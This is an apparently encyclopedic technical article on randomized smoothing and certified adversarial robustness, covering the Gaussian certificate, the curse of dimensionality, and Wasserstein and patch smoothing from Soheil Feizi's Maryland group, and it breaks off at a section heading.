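# Wasserstein, patch, center and policy smoothing: extensions of randomized smoothing from Soheil Feizi's circle at Maryland

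## How randomized smoothing proves robustness, and who extended it

Randomized smoothing makes a machine-learning model provably resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. It runs an ordinary model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. The frequency of that answer determines a distance within which no change to the input can alter the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form, for image classifiers facing one kind of attack. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at the University of Maryland extended it to other attacks and to models that do more than classify images.

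### Adversarial examples and certificates

Neural networks can give a wrong answer when somebody alters an input too slightly for a person to notice. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Biggio and colleagues described such attacks in 2013 as a computer security problem, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. The attacker computes the change, typically by following the model's gradients (the directions in which its output changes fastest) towards a different class. Large commercial models still have this weakness. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog, though this is a selected example and doesn't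 measure how often the models fail.

The best-known defence, adversarial training, feeds the model attacked inputs that a search algorithm finds during training. The search can miss the worst input, so a model that scores well against known attacks may still fail against a better search. Other defences cleaned the input or tried to detect tampering. Defences repeatedly withstood the attacks of their day, then failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that tests with fixed attacks also overstate how secure language models are against instructions hidden in the text they read, because a real attacker who knows the defence will design around it.

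A certificate replaces the search with a proof. The defender first fixes a threat model, the set of changes an attacker can make, and then proves that no change in that set can alter the answer for a given input. For images, the set usually contains every change up to some L2 size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 size of 1.0 is enough to move one value across its whole range, or to move 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each.

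Proving this directly from a network's weights is hard. Complete verification is NP-complete for common network types. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found no exact method that worked beyond about 100,000 activations, far too few for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing avoids this problem because its proof doesn't depend on the network's internals.

### The Gaussian certificate

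Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed smoothing as a provable defence, using a proof from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues improved the bound. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that can be certified from the available information.

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed model from a base model, which can be any classifier. It adds to every pixel value of an image *x* an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed model's answer at *x* is the class the base model is most likely to return for the noisy image, and *p* is the probability of that class.

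If an attacker shifts *x* by L2 distance ε, the noisy copies scatter around the shifted image instead of the original. When ε is small compared with σ, the two clouds of copies overlap heavily, so the mix of answers cannot change much. To bound this change, Cohen and colleagues consider every base model that returns the top class with probability *p* around *x*, and find the one that returns it least often around the shifted image. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, this worst-case model returns another class on exactly the points where the shift raises the probability density by the largest factor. For Gaussian noise, these points lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift.

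Only position along that one direction now matters, and along it the noise is a one-dimensional bell curve. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(*p*) away from *x*, and the shift brings the centre of the cloud ε closer to it. The top class therefore keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ε/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ε is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), which is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64. An attack of size 0.3 could at worst cut the top class from 90% of the noisy copies to 75%, and one of size 0.64 could cut it to 50%. Raising *p* to 0.99 at the same noise level increases the radius to about 1.16.

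No formula can guarantee a larger radius from *p* alone, because the flat-boundary model has the same *p* and changes its answer just past this radius. A real network may keep its answer farther out.

The argument applies to any event, not just the model predicting a particular class. If an event has probability *p* under Gaussian noise, it keeps probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ε/σ) after a shift of L2 size ε. The event could be that an output lands in a certain region or that a score passes a threshold, and the later extensions to structured outputs and to reward rely on such events.

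Lecuyer and colleagues proved a similar guarantee against attacks limited in L1 size (the sum of the absolute changes), using Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. A shift of L1 size ε changes the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^(ε/b), where *b* is the noise level divided by √2. The top class, with probability *p*₁, therefore stays ahead of the runner-up, with probability *p*₂, as long as ε is below (*b*/2)·ln(*p*₁/*p*₂).

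### Sampling, noise and accuracy

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to calculate a lower confidence bound on its probability, which they used in the formula in place of *p*. If the bound did not exceed one half, the procedure abstained. They set the chance of an invalid radius at 0.1% per input. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on *p* is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

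Certifying one ImageNet picture this way took 110 seconds. More recent work uses fewer samples, but Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, still count about 2,000 model runs per input, which they say is too much computation for many deployments. Without training a new model, they tune a quick test on unlabelled examples so that, averaged over future inputs, at most a chosen share (5% in their ImageNet experiment) pass the test even though an attack has changed the model's answer. Certification then takes a single run, but the guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each one. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with calculation and report using nearly ten times less compute per input.

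Smoothing is also no longer the only way to certify robustness on large images. Lipschitz networks, which are built to limit how fast the output can change, give exact certificates from one run. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. Smoothing still has the advantage of working with any base model. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that anyone has certified with the Lipschitz method at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

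Noise also lowers accuracy. A larger σ makes larger radii possible but destroys more of the image. Off-the-shelf classifiers do poorly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. A later approach cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, before passing it to the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, refined this by training the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test images both classified correctly and certified at the stated radius. Clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images classified correctly, is in brackets.

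| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

Much of the gain comes from the denoiser and a stronger classifier. At radius 0.5, an earlier version of the diffusion method already reached 68%, and the remaining six points equal six images in the 100-image test set that Hedayatnia and colleagues used. Small improvements in this field also need caution more generally. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies between training runs by more than most published gains. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily high average certified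 radius, a popular summary measure.

### The curse of dimensionality

Many attacks limit the largest change to any single pixel value, known as the L∞ size, instead of the L2 size. Smoothing is weak against these attacks. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, by the Maryland researchers Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine, Tom Goldstein and Soheil Feizi, explains why. It appeared in 2020 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In their argument, an image has *d* pixel values, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The sum of the noise has a standard deviation of only σ√*d*, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who adds the same small amount *t* to every value moves the sum by *td*. If the base model's answer depends only on the sum, a *t* of the order of σ/√*d* is enough to flip it. A certificate based on class probabilities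 alone cannot rule out such a base model, so the certified L∞ radius shrinks like 1/√*d*.

The L*ₖ* norm raises the changes to the power *k* instead of squaring them. For *k* above 2, the radius shrinks like 1/*d*^(1/2 − 1/*k*). At *k* = 2 the exponent is zero, so the radius does not shrink. An ImageNet picture has *d* = 150,528, so a certified L2 radius of 1.0 guarantees an L∞ radius of about 0.0026, less than one brightness step out of 255. Kumar concluded in *PhD Defense* that smoothing yields no meaningful L∞ certificates for images.

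Cohen and colleagues had suggested that sharper images tolerate more noise because they contain redundant detail, so σ might grow with √*d* and cancel the loss. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, and found that the 32 × 32 originals did get larger certificates than versions shrunk to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8. But ImageNet has a harder task as well as more pixels, and from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet the radius for norms above L2 fell almost as fast as the formula predicts. Their theorem covers noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel value. They suggested noise that depends on the input as a way forward.

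*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) takes a later bound from Wu and colleagues that puts a factor of 1/√*d* in front of the L2 radius too. The bound multiplies this factor by the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, that radius grows roughly like √*d*, which offsets the factor, so the bound does not contradict the earlier result.

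### Certificates and security

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. In the ImageNet experiment of Zargarbashi and colleagues, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of inputs at radius 0.14, but only 56% of inputs were both certified and correct, so one in five certified answers was wrong.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) base the strongest current criticism on this point. In *Position*, they argue that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Unlike researchers running a benchmark, the operator of a deployed system doesn't have the correct labels, and an image that an attacker has already altered can receive its own certificate. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) had demonstrated this by using changes that were large in L2 size but hard to see to move images so far into a wrong class that the model certified the wrong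 label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues add that many certified radii are too small to exclude invisible changes, and that L2 certificates are unlikely to cover rotations. Published certificates can also help an attacker. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used them to guide an attack that found minimal adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable methods.

Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They answer that the word "guarantee" invites users to neglect other safeguards. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a use of certificates that supports a better reply, although they do not present it as one. The operator certifies the input as received, which may already have been attacked, and abstains if certification fails. If the received image has a certified radius of *r* and the attacker moved it by no more than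 *r*, the original lies inside the certified region and gets the same answer. So an attack within the threat model cannot both change the answer and pass the check. Cullen and colleagues grant that the prediction holds for attackers who stay within the limit, so the disagreement is mostly about whether real attackers stay within it.

Rounding errors in software can also undermine a valid proof. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploited them to find adversarial examples inside the computed radii of simple digit classifiers, and *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) proposed a smoothing procedure meant to remain valid despite rounding.

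### The four Maryland extensions

Attackers may not respect an L2 limit, and one remedy is to prove certificates for other threat models. The Gaussian certificate also covers only a single classification, while many systems produce other kinds of output or act repeatedly. Soheil Feizi, an associate professor of computer science at Maryland who works on the reliability of AI systems, is an author of three of the four papers that address these problems.

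*Wasserstein Smoothing*, by Levine and Feizi (AISTATS 2020), certifies classifiers against attacks that shift pixel intensity from one part of an image to another. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, also by Levine and Feizi (NeurIPS 2020), defends against attackers who overwrite a square of pixels. *Center Smoothing* (NeurIPS 2021) bounds the change in complex outputs such as boxes and images. Its only authors are Kumar and Goldstein, who advised Kumar's doctoral work jointly with Feizi. *Policy Smoothing*, by Kumar, Levine and Feizi (ICLR 2022), certifies the total reward of an agent that acts over many steps while an attacker tampers with its observations.

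## Wasserstein smoothing: certifying against shifted pixel intensity

L1 and L2 distances compare images pixel by pixel. If a whole picture shifts one pixel to the right, a viewer hardly notices, but many pixel values change a lot. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, depends on how far the intensity moves, so it is small for such a shift. Wasserstein smoothing certifies classifiers against attacks bounded in this distance.

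### Wasserstein distance and the first attack

To compare two greyscale images, first scale each so that its pixel values add up to one. A transport plan lists how much intensity goes from each pixel of the first image to each pixel of the second. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one image into the other:

W(*x*, *x*′) = min Σ Π(*i*, *j*) · *d*(*i*, *j*),

where Π(*i*, *j*) is the amount that moves from pixel *i* to pixel *j*, and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between these pixels. A value of 0.1 could mean that 10% of the intensity moves by one pixel, or that 5% moves by two. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel costs about 1.

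Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, turned this distance into a threat model. Each small step of their attack changes the image in a direction that increases the classifier's error, then projects the result back onto the images within the allowed Wasserstein distance. Finding the exact projection is a large optimization problem, so they approximate it with Sinkhorn iteration. To save computation, they let intensity move only within a small window around each pixel. In colour images, it also stays within its own colour channel.

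### Describing a change as flows

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, gave the first certificate against attacks that shift intensity between pixels. They describe a change to an image by how much intensity crosses each border between neighbouring pixels.

Suppose a row of four pixels has intensities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An attacker moves 0.1 from the first pixel to the last, which leaves 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The 0.1 travels three places, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3. The same change can be described as a flow of 0.1 across each of the three borders between pixels, and these flows also add up to 0.3. If the attacker had moved the 0.1 only to the second pixel, the flows would have been 0.1, 0 and 0, with a total of 0.1. The L1 size of the change in pixel values is 0.2 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how far the intensity moves.

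In a single row of pixels, only one set of net flows turns one image into another. The net flow across a border equals the total intensity to its left before the change minus the total intensity to its left afterwards. At the third border, that is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

Wasserstein smoothing adds independent Laplace noise to each flow instead of each pixel. Suppose the three draws are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, where a negative flow runs to the left. The original row becomes 0.38, 0.33, 0.16 and 0.13, which still sums to one. The attack shifts the centre of this noise by 0.1 at each border, for a total L1 shift of 0.3, the same as the Wasserstein distance. The L1 certificate of Lecuyer and colleagues therefore applies to the flows unchanged.

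A two-dimensional image has flows across both the vertical and horizontal borders between pixels, 1,512 of them in a 28 × 28 image. Many sets of flows can now produce the same change, because intensity can run around a loop and end up where it started. Levine and Feizi prove, building on a 2007 result by Ling and Okada, that the smallest total flow still equals the Wasserstein distance, as long as *d* counts horizontal and vertical steps. With this distance, a long move adds exactly as much to the total as the chain of one-pixel moves that replaces it.

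The rest of the proof uses the fact that applying one set of flows and then another has the same effect as applying their sum. So adding flow noise to the attacked image is the same as adding flow noise to the original image, with the noise's centre shifted by the smallest set of flows that produces the attack. If the attack has Wasserstein size ρ, this shift has L1 size ρ. Noisy images can contain negative pixel values, but the proof works for any base model that accepts them.

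### The certified radius

In terms of the noise level σ, the limit in the L1 certificate is (σ/(2√2)) · ln(*p*₁/*p*₂). Levine and Feizi estimate only the top class's probability *p* and assume that the runner-up has all the rest, 1 − *p*. This gives a radius of

(σ/(2√2)) · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

in grid distance.

The attack of Wong and colleagues uses Euclidean distance, in which a diagonal move to the next pixel costs √2 instead of 2. An attack of a given Euclidean size can therefore be up to √2 times larger in grid distance. Dividing by √2 to allow for this gives the final formula:

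ρ = (σ/4) · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

With σ = 0.01 and *p* = 0.995, the logarithm is about 5.29 and ρ is about 0.013. No attacker can change the answer by moving 1.3% of the image's intensity by one pixel, or by any other set of moves with the same total of intensity times distance.

A simpler way to certify against the same attacks is to add ordinary Laplace noise to the pixels. Moving intensity lowers one pixel and raises another by the same amount, so the L1 change in pixel values is at most twice the Wasserstein distance. The L1 certificate from Laplace noise therefore also gives a Wasserstein certificate. For the same σ and *p*, its radius is smaller than with flow noise by a factor of √2.

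In practice, the advantage of flow noise is larger, because the base model performs better under it and *p* is higher. Suppose the total intensity of a *k* × *k* square helps to identify a digit. Pixel noise adds *k*² independent errors to this total, so its variance is *k*²σ². Flow noise inside the square only moves intensity between its pixels, so only flow across the 4*k* pixel borders around the edge changes the total, and the variance is 4*kσ*². For a 10 × 10 square, this is 40σ² instead of 100σ². For squares smaller than 4 × 4, flow noise gives the larger variance, and a single pixel away from the image's edge gets four times as much variance from flow noise as from pixel noise. This argument is only an intuition for why the base model does better, but the measured accuracies agree with it.

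### Results on digits and photographs

Levine and Feizi tested both kinds of noise on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. For each image they drew 10,000 noisy copies to bound *p* at 95% confidence. The median certified radius in the table is the largest radius at which the smoothed model correctly classifies at least half of the test images with a certificate.

| σ | Accuracy, flow noise | Median certified radius, flow noise | Accuracy, pixel noise | Median certified radius, pixel noise |
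|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

The best radius for flow noise is about twice the best for pixel noise. At σ = 0.01, the base model classifies 95% of images correctly under flow noise and 89% under pixel noise. The 0.0101 radius in the first row is the largest that 10,000 copies can certify at that noise level, so a larger sample would probably have increased it.

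On CIFAR-10, the best median radius was only 0.000223, at σ = 0.0002 and an accuracy of 77.6%. If an image's 3,072 pixel values average half of full brightness, this radius is equivalent to moving about a third of one value's full range to the neighbouring pixel. At the smallest noise level tested, accuracy was 87.0%, but the radius was less than half as large.

These radii are far too small to cover the changes that make the Wasserstein distance attractive. Shifting a whole image by one pixel changes it by a Wasserstein distance of about 75 times the best median radius on MNIST and about 4,500 times the best on CIFAR-10.

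Levine and Feizi also tested their smoothed models against the attack of Wong and colleagues. On MNIST, the attack needed a median radius about a hundred times the median certified radius. The smoothed model was more accurate than any earlier practical defence under small attacks, but the adversarial training of Wong and colleagues did better under large ones and was also more robust on CIFAR-10.

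### Tighter certificates and stronger attacks

A hundredfold gap can come from a loose certificate, a weak attack or both. The certificate is looser than it needs to be. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes the early bounds of Lecuyer and colleagues as sound but slack. In the case of Laplace noise, a short calculation shows how much there is to gain. All other classes together have probability 1 − *p*, and a shift of L1 size ε can multiply this by at most e^(√2ε/σ). The top class keeps its majority as long as the product stays below one half. In Euclidean distance, this gives a radius of

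(σ/2) · ln(1/(2(1 − *p*))),

which is never smaller than the published one. With σ = 0.01 and *p* = 0.995, it is 0.023 instead of 0.013, from the same noisy copies.

Other L1 certificates improve on the original by more. Lin and colleagues compare several on CIFAR-10, all with pixel noise. At an L1 radius of 1.0, certified accuracy is 33% with the certificate of Lecuyer and colleagues and 39% with a later one for Laplace noise by Teng and colleagues. It rises to 59% with uniform noise, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2020, and to 82% with the partly calculated certificate of Lin and colleagues. Turning flows into an image is a linear operation that can precede any network, so newer L1 certificates could in principle replace the old one in Wasserstein smoothing. The gains may differ, though, because flow noise affects the base model differently than pixel noise does.

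The attack was also weak. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced the problem to the approximate projection. In a test on random data, it returned points at distances between 0.27 and 0.44 when the target was 0.5, so the attack left part of its budget unused. With an exact projection, their attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3.4% at radius 0.005, while the older attack, even with better settings than the original ones, left it at 65.6%. At radius 0.001, the figures were 30.3% and 89.9%. A radius of 0.001 is only four or five times the median that Levine and Feizi certified on CIFAR-10, so their certificate is less negligible than the first attack made it seem.

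Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found a flaw in the threat model. Because it compares images only after scaling them to the same total brightness, a dimmed image has distance zero from the original. Dividing all pixel values by 30 made the adversarially trained MNIST model of Wong and colleagues misclassify 86% of the test set. Hu and colleagues therefore require an attack to preserve total brightness and keep every pixel value within its valid range. The flow certificate already assumes that total brightness is preserved, since flows never change it.

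Earlier attacks handled the second condition incorrectly. Wong and colleagues and Levine and Feizi both clipped invalid pixel values after the projection, which can push an image outside the allowed distance. This rarely mattered while the attack used less than half of its budget, but with stronger attacks, clipped images exceeded the limit by 50% on average. Hu and colleagues built the valid pixel range into the projection and took larger steps in a better direction. On MNIST, at a radius of about 0.13, their attack cut the accuracy of the same adversarially trained model from 94% to 39%.

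Wu and colleagues also used stronger attacks to make adversarial training more effective, raising accuracy at radius 0.005 on CIFAR-10 from 41.2% to 56.8%, measured against the strongest of three attacks on each image. Neither set of results includes an attack on a model with Wasserstein smoothing, so they don't show how much of the hundredfold gap remains.

Robustness to Wasserstein attacks also carried over poorly to ordinary image changes. Hu and colleagues compared their adversarially trained models with standard ones on shifted, rotated and blurred images. The clear benefit was for blurred CIFAR-10 images, where adversarial training raised accuracy under mild blur from 35% to 70%. On MNIST images rotated by 20 degrees, it lowered accuracy from 92% to 79%.

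In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) tried Wasserstein smoothing on heartbeat recordings. A recording is a single row of values, so the flows are unique and the distance is easy to compute. With σ = 0.01, they could certify all test recordings only at radii below 0.01. They then applied smoothing with σ = 0.1 to recordings that their attack had successfully altered. This restored some accuracy when the changes were small, but helped little beyond a distance of about 0.06, where the changes were still hard to see. When they let the attack change individual values more, smoothing helped very little at any distance.

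### Shifts of a whole data distribution

*Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the Maryland group, also uses the Wasserstein distance, but to compare two distributions of images instead of two images. Here the Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, probability must move between images to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between two images can be the L2 size of the change, or the strength of a colour shift that turns one into the other. A limit of ε applies to the average change, so an attacker can leave some images alone and change others a lot.

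Their model adds noise to each input once and returns the base model's answer. For Gaussian noise and L2 distance, they prove that its accuracy on the shifted distribution differs from its accuracy on the original one by at most

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

The proof pairs each original image with its shifted version. For a pair at distance *d*, the overlap between the two noise distributions limits the change in expected accuracy to the same expression with *d* in place of ε. This limit rises more slowly as *d* grows, so its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, accuracy can fall by at most about 8 percentage points.

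One such bound covers the entire distribution but, unlike Wasserstein smoothing, does not certify the answer for any individual image. Kumar and colleagues computed it from 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds per model on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a benchmark of photographed house numbers. They applied it to changes in colour, hue and brightness as well as to adversarial attacks.

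## Patch smoothing: certifying against an overwritten square of pixels

An attack limited in L2 or Wasserstein size adjusts pixels all over an image, so the attacker usually needs access to the digital file. Putting a sticker on a stop sign is easier, and it may fool a self-driving car's classifier even though people still recognise the sign. Patch smoothing certifies classifiers against such attacks, whatever the sticker shows and wherever it appears in the image.

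### The patch threat model

The attacker can change the pixels in one *m* × *m* square, anywhere in the image, to any values, but can't change the other pixels. The defender doesn't know where the square is, but assumes a maximum size. An attack called LaVAN cut ImageNet accuracy to zero with a square covering only about 2% of the image (42 × 42 pixels in a 299 × 299 picture).

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues broke the best practical defence of the time, cutting its ImageNet accuracy to 14%. In the same paper they gave the first certificate against patches. They used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values an attack could produce in each layer of the network. Training was slow, and they thought the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

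Levine and Feizi (2020) used smoothing instead, in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. Their method ablates the image rather than adding noise to it. Each ablation hides most of the image from the base model, so many of the ablated images contain no part of the patch.

They had already built an ablation defence against attacks that change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. Its base model sees only a few pixels, chosen independently at random. If the chance of including an attacked pixel is Δ, the attacker can change the answer on at most that share of the ablated images, so a class with a probability above ½ + Δ keeps its majority. This certificate covers a 5 × 5 patch, which changes at most 25 pixels, but the method doesn't take advantage of their being adjacent. On CIFAR-10 it certified at most 13% of images.

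Adjacent pixels are less likely to include part of the patch than the same number of pixels chosen independently. In an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, the chance that at least one of four independently chosen pixels lies in the patch is 0.463. If the four pixels form a 2 × 2 block, the chance is 0.25, because the block overlaps the patch in 16 of its 64 possible positions. A block also shows a connected part of the image, which is easier to classify than scattered pixels. This second advantage mattered more on MNIST, where the blocks and strips that Levine and Feizi compared with scattered pixels were slightly more likely to overlap the patch. But they showed many more pixels, and the base model's higher accuracy more than made up for the added risk.

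### Counting votes

Block smoothing shows the base model one *s* × *s* block at a time, while column smoothing shows it a strip *s* pixels wide and as tall as the image. Both methods replace all other pixels with a null value, encoded in extra colour channels so that no real colour can be mistaken for it. A strip can start at any column and wraps around at the edge, so an image *w* pixels wide has *w* overlapping strips.

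For each strip, the base model votes for every class whose score passes a threshold. It may vote for several classes, or for none if the strip shows nothing useful. The smoothed model returns the class with the most votes, and ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order.

A patch *m* pixels wide overlaps a strip only if the strip starts at one of *m* + *s* − 1 columns. On every other strip, the base model receives exactly the same input as before and gives the same answer. On each strip that the patch touches, the attacker can at worst take one vote from the leading class and give one to a rival. The lead therefore shrinks by at most

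2(*m* + *s* − 1),

and a lead of this size is safe, apart from ties. For block smoothing, the patch touches (*m* + *s* − 1)² blocks, and the safe lead is twice that number.

CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide. With *m* = 5 and *s* = 4, the patch touches 8 of the 32 strips. If the vote is 24 to 8, an attacker who flips 8 votes makes it 16 to 16, and the order of the classes breaks the tie. A lead of 16 votes is therefore enough if the leading class wins ties, and a lead of 17 is enough if the rival does.

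Wider strips show more of the image, but the patch overlaps more of them. On CIFAR-10, widening the strips from 1 pixel to 4 raised clean accuracy from 73% to 84% and certified accuracy from 51% to 58%. At 11 pixels, clean accuracy reached 92%, but certified accuracy fell to 45%. Blocks did slightly worse than strips, with a best certified accuracy of 56%.

### Removing the randomness

The earlier ablation defence worked best on MNIST with 45 of the 784 pixels visible. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose those pixels, so the defence could only check a sample of the choices. Column smoothing has only 32 strips on CIFAR-10 and checks them all. This removes the sampling error, so the certificate holds with certainty instead of with 95% confidence.

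Exact counts also make images easier to certify, because the defender no longer has to assume that all the votes the top class didn't get went to a single rival. Under that assumption, the top class in the CIFAR-10 example would need more than 24 of the 32 votes. With exact counts, 19 votes are enough if no other class has more than two.

Levine and Feizi measured this gain by running column smoothing with random sampling and with exact counting, each at its best strip width. On CIFAR-10, exact counting raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%, and the voting threshold added less than a point. On MNIST, exact counting raised it from 16.3% to 22.2%, and the threshold then raised it to 53.2%. Many strips of a digit image are completely black, and without the option to abstain, the base model has to assign them to some class.

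Exact counting also takes less computation. Column smoothing runs the base model 32 times for a CIFAR-10 image, while the earlier defence needed 10,000 to 100,000 runs. An ImageNet image has many more columns and took about 2.5 seconds of GPU time, compared with 0.006 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Results and warnings

The table gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Benchmark and patch | Chiang and colleagues | Levine and Feizi |
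|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
| ImageNet, 42 × 42 | none | 13.9% (44.6%) |

The older method remained better on MNIST. On ImageNet, the certified accuracy of 13.9% is about the same as the 14% that the broken practical defence retained under one attack. The practical defence had a much higher clean accuracy, 71%, but another attack could reduce its accuracy below 14%.

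Levine and Feizi warned that provable guarantees may make users overconfident in machine learning, a concern that Cullen and colleagues raised much more forcefully five years later. Levine and Feizi's own guarantee covers only patches. Under an attack that changed every pixel slightly, their smoothed CIFAR-10 model was somewhat less accurate than an undefended one. They also warned that the technique could make it harder for people to thwart unwanted surveillance.

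### PatchGuard and the size of the patch

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) generalised the idea to any network whose local features each depend on a small region of the image. For each class, the defence finds the window of features with the most evidence for that class and deletes it, then compares the classes by their remaining evidence. The window is as large as the area of features that a patch can corrupt.

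For a wrong class, the defence deletes either the patch or another window with at least as much evidence, so that class ends up with no more than the evidence outside the patch. The true class can lose two windows, one that the attacker blanks out and one that the defence deletes. If it still has more evidence than every wrong class for every patch position, the image is certified.

The new rule raised the certified accuracy of column smoothing on ImageNet from 14.0% to 15.7% against a patch covering 2% of the image. PatchGuard reached 26.0% with BagNet, a convolutional network whose features each depend on only a small region of the image.

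The weakness is that the defender must fix the window size in advance. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, call the guarantees "brittle" because a model set up for one patch size has no certified robustness against a slightly larger patch. A bigger window covers bigger patches but deletes more of the useful evidence.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) object in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* that smoothing, too, needs the patch size, which a real defender doesn't know. The objection is weaker for column smoothing, which uses the size only to compute the certificate. The defender can use the same votes to find how large a patch the image can withstand, but still has to judge whether that is large enough. With strips 4 pixels wide, a lead of 16 votes is enough for a 5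 × 5 patch and a lead of 24 for a 9 × 9 patch, apart from ties.

Vote counting can also certify that the true class stays among the top *k* answers, as a product search might require. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, found that earlier methods counted the attacker's votes more than once. Suppose a patch touches three strips, all of which voted for "panda", and the other strips give panda six votes and cat and dog four each. The older analysis adds three votes each to cat and dog, which would put panda third. But the attacker has only three votes in total and would need four to bring both rivals level with panda, so panda stays in the top two. With a 96 × 96 patch, about 18% of an ImageNet picture, the new method certifies up to 57.3% of images, while PatchGuard certifies none.

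### Better base models

Salman and colleagues kept Levine and Feizi's certificate but replaced the convolutional base model with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and relates each one to all the others. A vision transformer can skip the hidden squares, which saves time, and it handles mostly hidden images better than a convolutional network does.

With strips 19 pixels wide and a 2% patch, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 18.3% for a standard convolutional network and 38.3% for the largest transformer, so the low ImageNet result of 2020 was due in large part to the base model. The time for 1,024 images fell from 150 seconds to 32. Using only every tenth strip cut the time further to 3 seconds, with certified accuracy at 36.9%.

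### Masking the patch

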